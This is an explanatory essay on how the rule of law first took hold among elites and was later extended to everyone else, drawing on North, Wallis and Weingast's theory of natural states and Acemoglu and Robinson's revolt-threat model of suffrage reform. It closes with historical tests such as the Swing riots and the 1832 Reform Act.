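# Rule of law among elites first, and its extension to everyone else

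## What it means for elites to have law among themselves

The rule of law usually means that general, public rules bind everyone in a country, including its rulers, and that courts apply those rules to everyone in the same way. Few societies have come close to this. In some others, powerful people could hold one another to rules in court, while most of the population depended on a lord, an owner or a patron for safety.

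In *Violence and Social Orders* (2009), the economists Douglass North and John Wallis and the political scientist Barry Weingast argue that law that applies regardless of who a person is began as an arrangement among powerful people who had reason to fear each other. A few countries, including Britain, France and the United States, extended it to the wider population during the nineteenth century.

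### The coalition that keeps the peace

North and colleagues imagine two armed leaders in a land with no effective government. If one lays down his weapons, the other may kill him, so both stay armed and keep fighting. Each will stop only if he can see that the other would lose by attacking. They can create this situation by dividing the land, labour and trade between them and recognising each other's control. Fields and workers yield more in peace than in war, and economists call the extra income a rent, meaning a return above what an asset would earn in its next best use. Each leader knows that the other would forfeit his rent by attacking, so both can stop fighting while staying armed. North and colleagues present this as a thought experiment and do not claim that the first states arose this way.

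Actual coalitions also include priests, traders, judges and politicians, because somebody has to gather the income that the peace makes possible. From here on, an *elite* is a person who leads one of a society's powerful organizations, whether armed, political, economic or religious. The *dominant coalition* is the alliance of elites whose cooperation keeps the peace and who share its gains. Its members are rivals as much as partners, and they do not form a unified class.

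A *natural state*, or limited access order, is a society that restrains violence by reserving valuable privileges for elites. One of the most valuable is the right to form an organization whose members can call on the state to enforce their agreements. In an *open access order*, any citizen may form such organizations and use the law on the same terms. North and colleagues estimated in 2009 that perhaps 25 countries, with 15 percent of the world's people, had open access orders, and that everyone else lived in natural states.

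People outside the elite in a natural state get some protection through patrons. A client gives his patron part of what he produces, and the patron shields him from the clients of other patrons. In North and colleagues' analysis, the client can trust this bargain because his payments over the years are worth more to the patron than the protection costs. His safety depends on his tie to the patron, and lasts as long as the patron is strong and finds him worth keeping.

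### Unbiased law, fair law and law for everyone

Wallis (2022), in *An Alternative Institutional Approach to Rules, Organizations, and Development*, defines *impersonal rules* as "rules that treat everyone the same" and dates their first broad use to the middle of the nineteenth century. For a rule to be impersonal, officials must both write and enforce it without regard to who the person is. A statute that names nobody is still a personal rule if the judge's ruling depends on the defendant's family connections.

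Law among elites can look much like a looser arrangement that Wallis and North, in *Coordination and Coercion* (2012), call "anonymous" rules. These rules let strangers deal with each other because each knows what organization the other belongs to. A merchant might give credit to a stranger from a known guild but refuse it to a stranger who belongs to none. Impersonal rules would treat both strangers the same. Wallis and North hold that most societies can support anonymous rules but not impersonal ones.

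"Everyone" in Wallis's definition needs some care, because a rule can treat everyone in a category the same and ignore everyone outside it. North and colleagues compare legal systems on four dimensions: the activities that the law regulates, the people whom the courts will hear, the number of categories into which the law sorts people, and the degree of bias in enforcement. Talk of "the rule of law" tends to blur these, and three properties in particular need separating:

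- A court applies a rule *without bias* when it gives the same result to any two people whom the rule places in the same category.
- A rule has *fair content* when the categories, and what the law attaches to them, are ones that people on the losing side would have reason to accept.
- A rule *covers everyone* when nobody in the territory falls outside its protection.

Rule of law for elites requires only that the law be applied without bias within the elite. North and colleagues say in a footnote that they mean the laws are "applied fairly, not that the laws are fair." All individuals of a certain class or standing must receive the same treatment, so dukes and knights could live under different rules as long as all dukes were treated alike. A few pages later they write more strongly, of laws that apply equally to all elites. The stronger version matters more to their theory, because every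 elite has a reason to defend a right that all elites hold. From here on, "rule of law for elites" refers to the stronger version.

Their example of law that grades people by rank is the Salic law, a Frankish code from around the year 500. A killer owed compensation that depended on whom he had killed. Leyendecker's *The Punishment of servi in Merovingian and Carolingian Legal Texts* (2025) gives the amounts as 200 solidi (gold coins) for a free Frank, 600 for a man in the king's personal following, 100 for a Roman and 30 for a slave. The offender's rank also mattered. A free man who stole something worth two denarii (a fortieth of a solidus each) owed 15 solidi, while a slave received 120 lashes or paid three solidi for the same theft. If the stolen goods were worth 40 denarii, a slave faced castration or a payment of six solidi. A free man owed 35 solidi plus the value of the goods and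 the fines for delay, according to the translation in the Medieval Sourcebook's *The Law of the Salian Franks* (1996).

A judge who enforced every one of these sums exactly, whoever the parties were and whatever friends they had, would have applied the law without bias, but hardly anyone now would call that law fair. It is harder to decide whether the law covered everyone. Slaves appear throughout the code, but the clause Leyendecker quotes for the 30 solidi sets the same price for stealing a skilled slave, such as a smith or a swineherd, as for killing him. When one slave killed another, the two owners divided the killer between them, which one historian takes to mean that they divided his labour. These clauses seem to protect owners. Leyendecker also points out that the code leaves out offences within a household, so it has no rule for how a master might punish a slave who stole from him.

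The unbiased judge is an assumption. Leyendecker warns that the code is not evidence of how far people followed it, and North and colleagues think that powerful Franks probably got better treatment. They explain the graded tariff by arguing that formal rules soon go unenforced when they conflict with the real distribution of power. Setting penalties by rank let lawmakers produce a law that had some chance of being enforced among people of very unequal power. A fixed payment also gave families something to accept in place of revenge.

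English land law shows a different combination of impersonal rules and restricted access. "Freeholder" was an impersonal category because it depended on the terms by which a man held his land, not on who he was. In medieval England, every freeholder could take a land dispute to the king's courts, but nobody else could, whatever the merits of their case.

### Legal protection and the vote

*Extension* means giving people outside the elite the same legal protection that elites have, with or without the vote. Legal protection and the vote often come together, so they are easy to confuse. All English freeholders, for example, could defend their land in court, but only those with enough land could vote.

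People can also have the vote and still face officials who sell or withhold licences depending on who is asking. Indian citizens choose their governments in contested elections, yet North and colleagues cite a 2007 study of corruption there, by Bertrand, Djankov, Hanna and Mullainathan, as evidence that natural states cannot issue even a driving licence impersonally.

This limits what the statistics can prove. According to North and colleagues, the most common approach in research on democracy counts a country as democratic if it holds elections and the party in power has changed at least once. The Polity IV index, which they use in their own comparison of rich countries, scores the competitiveness of political participation, how a country recruits its chief executive, and the constraints on that executive. The last of these comes closest to measuring law, but neither measure records what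 happens when a tenant sues his landlord. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, whose 2006 book is the best-known rival to North and colleagues' account, also ask about democracy, specifically why an elite would ever create institutions that hand power to the majority.

Evidence about the vote is still relevant to legal protection, because voters can reward politicians who give them usable courts and punish those who take them away. But whether they did so has to be shown separately. A finding that frightened elites widened the suffrage does not show that they widened access to impartial justice. In a country where ordinary people could already sue, the wider suffrage may have come centuries too late to explain why they could.

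### Extending law and keeping it

People who have legal protection can lose it. North and colleagues insist that nothing steadily pushes societies from privilege toward rights. Elites gain from turning their personal privileges into shared rights, which are easier to defend, but they have an equally strong reason to turn rights back into privileges. Their coalition holds together only while what each member receives roughly matches the trouble he could cause. When one faction grows stronger, it demands more and may threaten to fight, and the others may find it easiest to satisfy that faction by taking back what they had promised to somebody else. In the 1930s, the Nazi government forced independent organizations into the orbit of the German state. Writing in 2009, North and colleagues thought that Bolivia, Venezuela and Russia were moving in the same direction, as their governments nationalized,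 controlled or outlawed independent organizations.

Elites may keep honouring the law for different reasons than those that led them to extend it. A king might open his courts to peasants because he needs them in his army. That reason disappears when the war ends, but if the peasants have also gained the right to form organizations, they can act together when someone threatens their interests. North and colleagues credit such organizations with much of the stability of open access orders. Keeping legal protection may therefore be easier than winning it. However, the organizations may have power only because their members can withhold work, taxes or military service, in which case the protection is only as secure as the elites' need for those things.

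History provides more evidence about the extension of legal protection, because there are many cases of people gaining it. Most people in today's open access orders already have that protection, so the question for them is whether they would keep it.

### Why the reasons matter

In *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume imagined rational creatures living among humans but too weak in body and mind ever to make anyone feel the effects of their resentment. He thought we would have a duty of humanity to treat them gently, but we would owe them no justice, and they could hold no right or property against us. He added that Europeans had been tempted to imagine that they stood in this relation to the Indians, and had thrown off all restraints of justice "and even of humanity".

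Even if this is wrong about what people owe each other, it may describe how the strong behave. If it does, legal protection depends on being able to resist the powerful or having something they want. Hume's more hopeful observation in the same section has a similar basis, since he says that justice extends further as separate societies find their dealings with each other useful.

North and colleagues argue that elites who had secured impersonal rights for themselves sometimes stood to gain by extending those rights more widely. There are several other explanations for why elites extended them. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that elites gave up power when they expected to lose more in a revolution. A second explanation is that the powerful needed other people's labour, money and military service, and got more of each from people whose rights were secure. A third is that elites quarrelled among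 themselves, and one faction extended rights to outsiders to gain an advantage over another. A fourth is that moral conviction and law itself led elites to extend rights, since people who justify a rule in general terms find it awkward to refuse others who invoke it. Several of these explanations could be true of the same country in the same decade.

The other question concerns a small group that controlled advanced AI and could use it to produce goods and field armed force with few human helpers. Would its members keep common rules among themselves but drop them toward everyone else? They would still have reason to fear each other, much like the two armed leaders dividing their land, but they would no longer need the majority's work, taxes or military service. Rules could hold within the group and not outside it, as in medieval England, where freeholders could defend their land in the king's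 courts but their unfree neighbours could not.

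## How elites come to accept common rules

The two armed leaders who divided their land to stop fighting have a bargain but no law yet. Wallis and North point out that the rents that keep each leader peaceful come from the land and people he controls, not from a shared source.

The bargain also gives each leader more power over his own clients, because he can call on the other leader for help if they defy him. In Wallis and North's sketch, people in this society can rely on only two rules: leader B treats leader A as being in the right when A quarrels with one of his clients, and A does the same for B. With that backing, each leader can run a larger organization than he could alone, so he earns more and has more to lose from a war.

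These rules are personal because they depend on who A and B are. If the same rules applied to everyone, A and B would lose the special advantages that give them a reason to keep the peace. They would also find it hard to offer their clients impersonal justice, even if they wanted to. Suppose B is judging one of A's clients. A can intercede with B and charge the client for the favour, so both leaders profit from a system in which such intervention can change the verdict. Wallis and North cite research by Alston and Ferrie on the American South, where wealthy white patrons still earned rents in the mid-twentieth century by interceding for poor white and black clients.

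Larger natural states have more elaborate privileges of the same kind. When Charlemagne granted an abbey certain revenues and tax exemptions, he gave its abbot different powers from those of other abbots. Wallis (2014), in *Leviathan Denied*, calls personal rules like these "identity rules". He thinks the powerful benefit even more from biased enforcement than from favourable wording. It isn't obvious why people with such privileges would agree to be treated like their rivals.

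### Turning privileges into rights

North and colleagues first ask why elites would turn their personal privileges into rights that all elites hold, and how elites would then protect those rights from each other. They think that most accounts start too late, by asking why elites would share power with everyone else.

Part of their answer is precedent. A lord with a unique privilege has to defend it alone, because the other lords lose nothing if the king takes it away, and one of them may even get it. But if every lord holds the same right, violating it in one case sets a precedent for violating it in others, so lords have a reason to defend even a man they dislike.

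But a precedent frightens people only if they expect the next case to go the same way. A king could say that the lord he had ruined was a traitor and that loyal men had nothing to fear. English kings and parliaments did this through attainder for treason, which cost a noble his lands and often his life. So the precedent argument works best where courts already treat like cases alike, which is part of what it is supposed to explain.

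Elites also accept common rules because equal rights make property more valuable. If the security of a title depends on its owner's political power, land tends to end up with powerful people, whether or not they use it well. If all elites have equally secure titles, whoever can get the most out of the land can afford to outbid the others, and the seller gets a better price.

Wallis and North apply the same reasoning to company shares. Suppose courts treat a share differently depending on whether a king, a noble or a commoner owns it. A buyer cannot tell what his share is worth, because the result of any future dispute will depend on who the other shareholders are at the time. Shares will gradually pass to the king and the great nobles, and other people will buy them only if they have a patron to protect them. All these people could gain if the courts treated every share the same.

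Elites still have to weigh these gains against the chance of coming out on top under the old system. Wallis and North set out the choice in a simple model. Let W be what a member of the coalition gains when his faction rules, and q the chance that it will rule. He gets nothing when it does not, so his place in the coalition is worth W × q. Now suppose the members consider giving all elites an equal right to form organizations. The right is worth C to him if the coalition honours it, and p is the chance that it will. He prefers the shared right when

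C × p > W × q

For example, suppose a member of the elite would gain 100 if his faction ruled, and he gives it a 40 percent chance of ruling. That chance is worth 40 to him. A shared right would be worth 60 if the others honoured it. If he thinks there is an even chance that they will, the right is worth only 30 to him, less than his chance of ruling. If he puts the chance that they will honour it at 80 percent, the right is worth 48, and he should accept it.

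Wallis and North think that p is low in most natural states because coalitions there often break their promises. Their condition must also hold for every member, and it is hardest to meet for someone who is almost certain to rule. The model therefore suggests that elites will accept common rules when they trust each other's promises and do not know who will rule. It may understate how much they would want such rules, since it assigns losing a value of zero, and Wallis and North note that in many societies the losers were killed.

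### English land law

North and colleagues describe three conditions that could make elites' promises to each other more reliable: rule of law for elites, perpetually lived organizations (including the state itself), and consolidated political control of the military. They call these the *doorstep conditions* because a society that meets them is at the threshold of an open access order but may never cross it. In the first countries to cross it, the conditions built on one another, starting with rule of law for elites, although North and colleagues are not sure that the sequence matters.

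North and colleagues' main example of rule of law for elites is English land law. In his coronation oath of 1100, Henry I promised that when a tenant died, his heirs could take over the land after paying a just "relief", or inheritance fee. This promise was the origin of a right of inheritance that all freeholders shared. But for centuries afterwards, the security of a lord's title depended on how powerful he was. During what North and colleagues call the land wars, stronger lords had an advantage in enforcing their claims in court.

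The largest of these conflicts was the Wars of the Roses, fought between rival factions of nobles in the fifteenth century. North and colleagues think historians have paid too much attention to disputes between kings and nobles and too little to disputes among nobles. In their view, landowners mostly needed protection from other landowners.

Land law changed slowly, and partly by accident. The Chancery and the common law courts both belonged to the king but competed for cases and revenue, and many of the changes came out of that competition. Landowners gained the right to leave land by will. The various kinds of elite landholding gradually gave way to a single one, "free and common socage", which required no military service. North and colleagues write that with the Tenures Abolition Act of 1660, England "finally possessed rule of law for elite land".

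Equal titles made dealings in land impersonal. As late as the sixteenth century, anyone buying or selling a manor had to consider how powerful the other party was. Equal titles removed that worry, but only for freeholders. Copyholders, who held their land by the custom of the manor, still lacked the freeholders' political rights.

The case gives less support to the precedent argument. English landowners had shared a right of inheritance for more than three centuries when they fought the Wars of the Roses, so sharing a right was not enough to make them defend it together. North and colleagues could reply that the law still sorted landowners into several categories at that time, and that the argument applies fully only once all elites hold the same rights. Even so, 560 years is a long time for elites to spend making a change that was in their common interest.

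### Organizations that outlive their members

A partnership has to be formed again whenever a partner dies or leaves, while a corporation carries on. This makes dealings more impersonal, because people can contract with a corporation without worrying about who will run it in twenty years. North and colleagues give the example of an insurance contract that pays out after everyone who signed it has died, to people who were not yet born when it was signed.

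A state cannot guarantee that a company will outlive its members unless the state itself outlives its ruler, because someone has to enforce the company's charter. If the state is only a ruler and his allies, his successor has no obligation to keep his promises. A company that he charters "for ever" can count on its charter only while he and his allies hold power. Roman lawyers could treat a town or an association as a legal person, but the emperor was the source of all law and could dissolve any organization. In fifteenth- and sixteenth-century Europe, some kings claimed that no king could bind his successors, which would let a king take back land that his predecessor had sold.

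Europeans separated the king's office from the man who held it. Crown property belonged to the office, and the king could give it away only with the consent of a body such as a parliament, whose members also sat by virtue of their offices. When Edward IV seized the throne in the fifteenth century, he tried to treat the Duchy of Lancaster as his personal property. Parliament responded by making the duchy a corporation, which the king controlled only as king.

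The consenting body must also be permanent, or nobody will be there to hold later kings to the arrangement. The medieval church had this problem after the Council of Constance, which met in 1414 and claimed authority over the pope. Councils were supposed to meet regularly afterwards, but by the middle of the century the popes had stopped calling them, and no council was sitting that could make them resume.

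Even modern governments were slow to become independent of the people who ran them. In almost every state of the early United States, the treasurer legally owned his accounts and the money in them. When he died or left office, the state had to audit his books and sometimes spent years in court trying to recover missing money.

Corporations are also of limited use if the courts are unreliable. North and colleagues give the example of Mexico, where banks could incorporate with a legally perpetual life but always risked nationalization. Even powerful bank owners could not get the courts to enforce property rights in land clearly enough to support mortgage lending.

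### Control of the military

In most natural states, many elites have armed followers, and traders and priests attach themselves to one of these elites for protection. Deals between people with different protectors are risky because the two sides may become enemies if fighting breaks out, so a merchant has to consider whose side the other party would be on. This matters much less if a single organization controls all the soldiers and everyone knows the rules for using them.

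Elites who give up their own soldiers take a serious risk. North and colleagues warn that a natural state in which one faction takes control of the military is "very likely to be a tyranny, not a society on the doorstep". They doubt that such a faction could keep control for long, because the other factions would have no reason to believe its promises. But their only named example of a natural state that consolidated control of its military is the Soviet Union, which lasted about seventy years.

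North and colleagues mean *political* control of the army. Civilian authorities choose the commanders, officers do not serve in the civilian government, the army cannot buy or sell major assets without permission, and nobody needs its active support to take or keep office. No other armed group can discipline such an army, so elites have to do it by other means, mainly money. Generals decide how to fight, while a separate body decides when to fight and how much to spend. That body can refuse the generals only if its members lead organizations with wealth and influence of their own, which is one reason perpetually lived organizations matter so much to the theory. North and colleagues admit that this is the hardest idea in their book to understand, and that the causes are too tangled to separate neatly.

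According to North and colleagues, no European country had consolidated control of its military in 1700, but Britain, France, the Dutch and the United States all had political control of theirs by 1800. France is a strange example, because General Napoleon Bonaparte had seized power in a coup in 1799. By their own tests, a country led by a serving general does not have political control of its army.

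The sociologist Charles Tilly attributed the change to war. Armies had become so large and expensive that states had to build the administration to pay for them or lose to states that did. North and colleagues reply that a bigger army had always been an advantage, and that few of the countries with large armies became open access orders before the end of the nineteenth century. Military competition was therefore not enough to produce the change, though it may have been necessary.

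Elites who met the doorstep conditions did not quickly gain impersonal rules. North and colleagues think that Athens, republican Rome and the Renaissance city-states of northern Italy reached the doorstep but got no further. Wallis and North cite studies showing that even elites could not form river improvement companies in early eighteenth-century Britain, or banks in early nineteenth-century Massachusetts, on equal terms. In *Organizations not Atoms*, Wallis (2022) estimates that roughly 75 percent of the laws made by the British Parliament and American state legislatures before 1850 were identity rules. English landowners therefore had equal titles for nearly two centuries while Parliament kept granting special favours. Wallis also concedes that the 2009 book did not establish how countries historically moved to open access.

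### Whether the rules rest on force

The seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes would have said, more simply, that powerful people obey rules because a stronger power can force them to. In *Leviathan*, he argued that people who fear each other may reasonably strike first, and that they can escape this situation only by submitting to a ruler or assembly strong enough to overpower any of them. In his account, this force makes cooperation possible. Wallis and North think that cooperation comes first.

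Wallis and North argue that a king cannot hold a united coalition of his own soldiers together by force. However strong he is, two or more of them can beat him if they act together, and he can coerce other people only because his soldiers choose to cooperate with him. Wallis and North think the soldiers stay because each gains more from the coalition than he would if it broke up.

People follow a rule when they would lose more than they gain by breaking it, either because someone would punish them or because others would stop dealing with them. If nobody is strong enough to punish the most powerful elites, only the prospect of losing those dealings can restrain them.

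Wallis and North's clearest example is the leopard-skin chief of the Nuer, a people in Sudan. After two families settled a feud, the chief performed a public ritual to confirm that it was over. He had no power to make either family keep the peace and did not punish anyone if the feud started again. But everyone, including people who had refused to share food with the other side, learned from the ritual that normal relations could resume. Early medieval European courts often had no means of enforcing their decisions either, but a powerful man who ignored a ruling risked being shut out by other elites.

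This could also explain why elites later let governments enforce rules against them. Many of the rules they accepted were *default rules*, which Wallis describes as "enforced but not followed". Marriage law, for example, mostly leaves couples to live as they like, but it determines what happens to their property and children if they separate. Wallis and North cite a study in which 90 percent of divorcing couples reached their own agreement. These couples could bargain knowing what a court would do if they failed to agree. Similarly, business partners could organize a company however they liked and fall back on the standard rules if they quarrelled. Wallis and North think elites felt that such laws gave them more freedom.

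Many governments have had powerful armies without coming close to enforcing impersonal rules, which suggests that force is not sufficient. But Wallis and North's examples do not show that the gains from cooperation are sufficient either. In *Prosperity and Violence* (2001), the political scientist Robert Bates argued that violence was rare among the Nuer because families were so ready to take revenge. The chief's ritual was valuable because it put an end to revenge, which people had good reason to fear. Similarly, a Frankish family that refused compensation could pursue a feud. In both cases, the threat of violence helped make a settlement attractive.

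Hobbes also had a reason to doubt that rents would keep the peace. He thought that a man may seek more power because he cannot otherwise be sure of keeping what he has. *Can Leviathan Make the Life of Man Less Solitary, Poor, Nasty, Brutish* points out that no level of abundance would then end the war of all against all. A leader with a large rent might attack a neighbour simply because he was afraid of losing the rent. Wallis and North's theory therefore holds only if elites believe that their rivals will continue to want peace, and the doorstep conditions are meant to support that belief.

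The word "united" also matters, because a ruler does not have to fight all his followers at once. If each of them expects the others to stay loyal, he can threaten or kill them one at a time. Wallis and North themselves mention Thomas Cromwell, who rose under Henry VIII partly by arranging the judicial murder of members of the ruling coalition. The men who carried out such killings needed a reason to obey, but that reason could have been fear of each other.

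A ruler has to keep enough armed people on his side to defeat the rest, and he can coerce everyone else. This gives him a reason to share the gains with his supporters, but not to treat all elites equally. He would need to treat them equally only if he could not tell which of them he might need later, or if they could organize against him. Wallis and North's argument assumes that fighters are roughly equal in strength, so that two can beat one. It would not apply to a ruler whose weapons worked without willing followers.

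## Extension forced by the threat of revolt

In a natural state, the people outside the dominant coalition greatly outnumber those in it. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue that European elites gave poorer people the vote because they feared a revolution. The elites did this even though they could expect poor voters to tax them.

### When revolt pays

The basic argument needs only two quantities. Let θ be the share of a country's income that goes to the rich, and μ the share that a revolt would destroy. Without a revolt, the poor receive 1 − θ. If they revolt and win, they take everything that is left, which is 1 − μ. They gain by revolting when

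1 − μ > 1 − θ, which is the same as θ > μ

Suppose total income is 100 and the rich receive 60, so θ = 0.6. If a revolt would destroy 40 (μ = 0.4), the poor would share 60 afterwards, instead of the 40 they have now. If it would destroy 80 (μ = 0.8), they would share only 20, so they would be better off accepting the inequality.

In the 2000 model, the amount a revolt would destroy changes from year to year. Most of the time it would destroy everything, so nobody revolts. Occasionally a lost war or a slump means that a revolt would destroy less, and the elite has to respond.

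Acemoglu and Robinson (2006) admit to using Occam's razor "rather brutally and heroically". In the 2000 model, every attempted revolt succeeds, and the winners can deny a share to anyone who did not take part. Real rebels may lose, and each would prefer that someone else took the risk. If the revolt in the first example had only an even chance of success, and failure left the poor with nothing, their expected gain would be 30, which is less than the 40 they have without revolting. Stronger police lower the chance of success, so they discourage revolt much as a higher μ does, and weapons run by AI might do the same.

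### Why elites give up power as well as money

An elite facing a temporary threat of revolt could pay people to stay calm, but once the threat passes, the elite will gain by ending the payments. This is a *commitment problem*, in which a party cannot make others believe its promise because it will later gain by breaking it.

To continue the example, the poor have 40 in an ordinary year and could have 60 in every future year by revolting now. Suppose the rich can hand over at most 30 a year, because at higher tax rates people would move their work and property where they can't be taxed. In a dangerous year the rich offer the full 30, which brings the poor to 70. But if only one year in ten is dangerous, and the rich pay only in those years, the poor can expect an average of 43 a year. If they care about the future nearly as much as the present, they should refuse the money and revolt.

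The vote solves this problem by changing who sets the taxes. A poor majority could vote itself the 30 every year, whether or not the rich still feared a revolt. The rich would pay more than they would in occasional bribes, but they would keep far more than after a revolution. The vote does not always prevent a revolt, however. If the rich could hand over only 10 a year, the poor would have 50 under democracy and would still prefer to revolt.

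By this reasoning, elites may be more likely to share power with people who can rarely threaten them than with people who threaten them all the time. Suppose the poor are so well organized that nine years in ten are dangerous. Payments of 30 in each of those years would give them an average of 67, more than they could get by revolting. Payments of about 22 would be enough to keep the peace, so the rich would not have to give up any power.

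Acemoglu and Robinson think this may explain why nineteenth-century Germany, which had the largest socialist party in Europe, built a welfare state, including insurance for workers, while Britain and France extended the franchise. German men over 25 could vote in national elections after 1870, but workers had no real control over the government because landlords controlled voting in the countryside and the parliament could not appoint ministers.

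The original result was too simple. If the poor expect to get the vote in the next crisis, they may accept money in this one, which gives the elite a reason to wait. But if the elite always waited, the poor would stop expecting the vote and would revolt. So an elite that faces rare threats cannot rely on payments forever, but it need not extend the vote in the first crisis. Acemoglu and Robinson revised the original proposition in *Why did the West Extend the Franchise? A Correction* (2018). Dower, Finkel, Gehlbach and Nafziger commented on the correction in *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020).

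The same four scholars had already tested the prediction in Russia, in *Collective Action and Representation in Autocracies* (2018). In 1864 the tsar's government created local assemblies called zemstvos and reserved some seats for peasants. The scholars compared the peasants' share of seats in each district with the frequency of peasant unrest in the decade before the reform. To deal with gaps in the records and other sources of bias, they used two older influences on unrest, the extent of serfdom and religious division. Peasants got less representation in districts where unrest had been more frequent.

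Few other theories of reform would predict this. However, the assemblies' later spending did not fit the idea that seats had served as a commitment to redistribute. Officials may also have had the simpler motive of keeping troublesome peasants away from power.

### Timing across Europe

If fear drives reform, elites should reject a proposal in calm years and accept something similar in dangerous ones. This happened in Sweden. In 1917 a coalition of Liberals and Social Democrats proposed full male suffrage, and Conservatives in parliament defeated it. A year later the German monarchy had collapsed, Sweden was in an economic crisis and workers were protesting for democracy. Acemoglu and Robinson cite historians who think these events frightened the Conservatives into accepting reform.

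The threat of revolt also led Britain to extend the vote, but more slowly. During the 1850s Lord John Russell tried several times to give the vote to better-off workers, arguing that this would prevent a revival of radicalism. The House of Commons was not worried enough to agree. After a sharp economic downturn and riots in Hyde Park in 1866, Parliament passed the Second Reform Act of 1867, which increased the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million and made workers the majority in every urban constituency.

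Unrest at home is an imperfect measure of how much elites fear revolt, because people may demonstrate when they think reform is near. In *Workers of the World, Unite!*, Aidt and Jensen (2014) therefore used revolutions in other countries to measure the threat European elites faced between 1820 and 1938. They found that suffrage reform tended to follow revolutions abroad. *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*, by Aidt, Leon and colleagues, draws the same conclusion from this work and from studies of Africa and of Britain in 1832.

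A revolution abroad frightens elites, but it may also persuade some of them that the old system is unjust, or show reformers that they can win. The theory predicts this pattern, but causes other than fear could also produce it.

The theory also applies only to people whose votes would redistribute income, and by two accounts it does not explain how women, half the adult population, got the vote. In *Conquered or Granted?*, Przeworski (2009) compared suffrage extensions around the world that were based on class with those that admitted women. He concluded that poorer men mostly won the vote by fighting for it, while parties later gave it to women in the hope of gaining an electoral advantage. Acemoglu and Robinson attribute votes for British women mainly to changing attitudes. Suffragettes cut telegraph lines and bombed railway stations, but they did not pose a serious threat of revolution.

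### The Swing riots and the Reform Act of 1832

The most detailed test of the theory concerns Britain's first Reform Act. Before it passed in 1832, at most 3 percent of English people could vote, and most of the growing industrial cities had no members of Parliament of their own. The Act moved seats from decayed boroughs to the cities and counties. In the boroughs it gave the vote to householders whose property was worth at least £10 a year. The electorate grew to between 4 and 6 percent of the population.

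Earl Grey's Whig government introduced the reform bill. The House of Commons approved it on 22 March 1831 by 302 votes to 301. That majority was too narrow to get the bill through the House of Lords, so Grey asked the king for an election. The Whigs supported the bill, and nearly all Tories opposed it. *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution* (Aidt and Franck, 2015) treats the election as a referendum on reform.

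Farm labourers had been rioting since the previous election, mainly over low wages, unemployment and the new threshing machines. They burned haystacks, broke machines and sent landowners threatening letters signed "Captain Swing". Aidt and Franck mapped 2,818 of these Swing riots and counted those within ten kilometres of each of the 244 English constituencies. They tested whether places with more riots elected more Whigs, after allowing for the results of the 1826 election and local conditions such as patronage and employment.

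Each additional riot was associated with a 0.47 percentage point increase in the share of seats that Whigs won. The average share rose from 42.9 percent in 1830 to 56.6 percent in 1831, and by this estimate the riots account for 5.2 of those 13.7 points. Aidt and Franck describe this as about half of the increase, but it is closer to two-fifths.

Riots may have been more common in places that were turning to the Whigs for some other reason. To isolate the effect of the riots, Aidt and Franck relied on how they spread, which was along the roads from near Sevenoaks in Kent. A town's walking time from Sevenoaks should have affected how many riots it saw, and should have affected its politics only through those riots. Using this method, they estimated that each riot added about 2.5 percentage points to the Whig share.

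That number is hard to accept. The average constituency had 9.5 riots nearby, so it would imply that the riots added about 24 points and that the Whigs would have lost ground without them. The method also worked poorly after controlling for each constituency's latitude and longitude, because walking time then did little to predict where riots happened.

Comparing different elections gives more convincing evidence. Places with more Swing riots shifted towards the Whigs in 1831, but the riots had no clear relationship with results in 1826, 1830 or 1835. Riots between 50 and 75 kilometres away made no clear difference in 1831 either. Voters seem to have reacted to violence they saw themselves or heard about from neighbours.

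Members of Parliament reacted less to the violence than local voters did. *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?* (2019), also by Aidt and Franck, examines how individual members voted on 22 March 1831. Peaceful agitation and mass support for reform played an important role. Some members also stood to gain because their constituencies were in counties that would receive more seats. Violence in towns influenced members somewhat, but violence in the countryside did not. Local voters may have been more frightened because they lived closer to the burning haystacks. Even so, a theory that elites make concessions out of fear should apply to the members, since they passed the law.

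Fear of revolt may have mattered more in the bill's final stage. After the Lords rejected the bill and months of negotiation failed, Grey offered his resignation in May 1832, and unrest spread through the cities of the Midlands and the north. The king then promised to create enough new lords to pass the bill, and the Tory lords gave way. Aidt and Franck did not test this stage statistically.

Historians have often relied on Grey's own statements. Acemoglu and Robinson quote him telling Parliament, "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow." Osborne (2024) argues in *Comment on a passage in "Why did the West extend the franchise?"* that they misinterpret Grey's statements and make other errors in presenting the evidence. *The Political Economy of Suffrage Reform* argues instead that the Whigs mainly wanted to limit the power of the Crown and its allies among the lords. The Whig leaders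 had favoured limited reform long before the riots, and Aidt and Franck do not claim to explain why. They think Parliament would eventually have reformed itself anyway, "but not in 1832".

### Who got the vote

The labourers who rioted did not get the vote in 1832. The government sent troops against them and set up special commissions to try them quickly. Some working men elsewhere were also worse off. The blog post *'biggest shake-up since 1832'* (2010) describes how the £10 rule replaced broader franchises in a few large boroughs, including Preston and Westminster.

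The 1832 Reform Act is a problem for the simple model, in which the people who threaten revolt receive power. Acemoglu and Robinson say in a footnote that a partial extension has no value as a commitment unless it makes the poor a majority of voters, and the Act fell far short of that. *The Political Economy of Suffrage Reform* adds that redistribution began only decades later, although the model predicts it as soon as the poor gain power.

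Acemoglu and Robinson suggest adding a middle class to the model to explain gradual reform. Aidt and Franck interpret the election similarly. In their view, voters feared that radicals and discontented middle-class people would use the rioters to start a revolution, and hoped that a limited extension would satisfy enough of these potential leaders.

This is plausible, but it changes what the theory implies. An elite that can prevent a revolution by winning over its potential leaders has less reason to offer anything to their followers. Fear of revolt then enlarges the elite, and the extension may stop well short of the people who took the risks. Many British workers did get the vote in 1867, but by then they had organizations such as the Reform League to lead them.

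### Reform without revolt and revolt without reform

Many countries became democratic without an obvious threat from the masses. Haggard and Kaufman (2012), in *Inequality and Regime Change*, examined transitions to democracy between 1980 and 2000 and found conflict between elites and the masses over distribution in just over half of them.

Defenders of the theory can reply that sensible elites reform before a crowd forms. That may be true, but it makes the theory difficult to refute, because a reform would fit it whether or not unrest came first. To tell foresight from indifference to the threat of revolt, historians need evidence that elites who reformed in calm periods actually expected trouble.

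Elites may also have had less control over events than they do in the model. Treisman (2020), in *Democracy by Mistake*, looked at every democratization between 1800 and 2015. He found that some rulers deliberately chose reform, as Frederick VII of Denmark did when he accepted a constitutional monarchy in 1848, but that most cases were messier.

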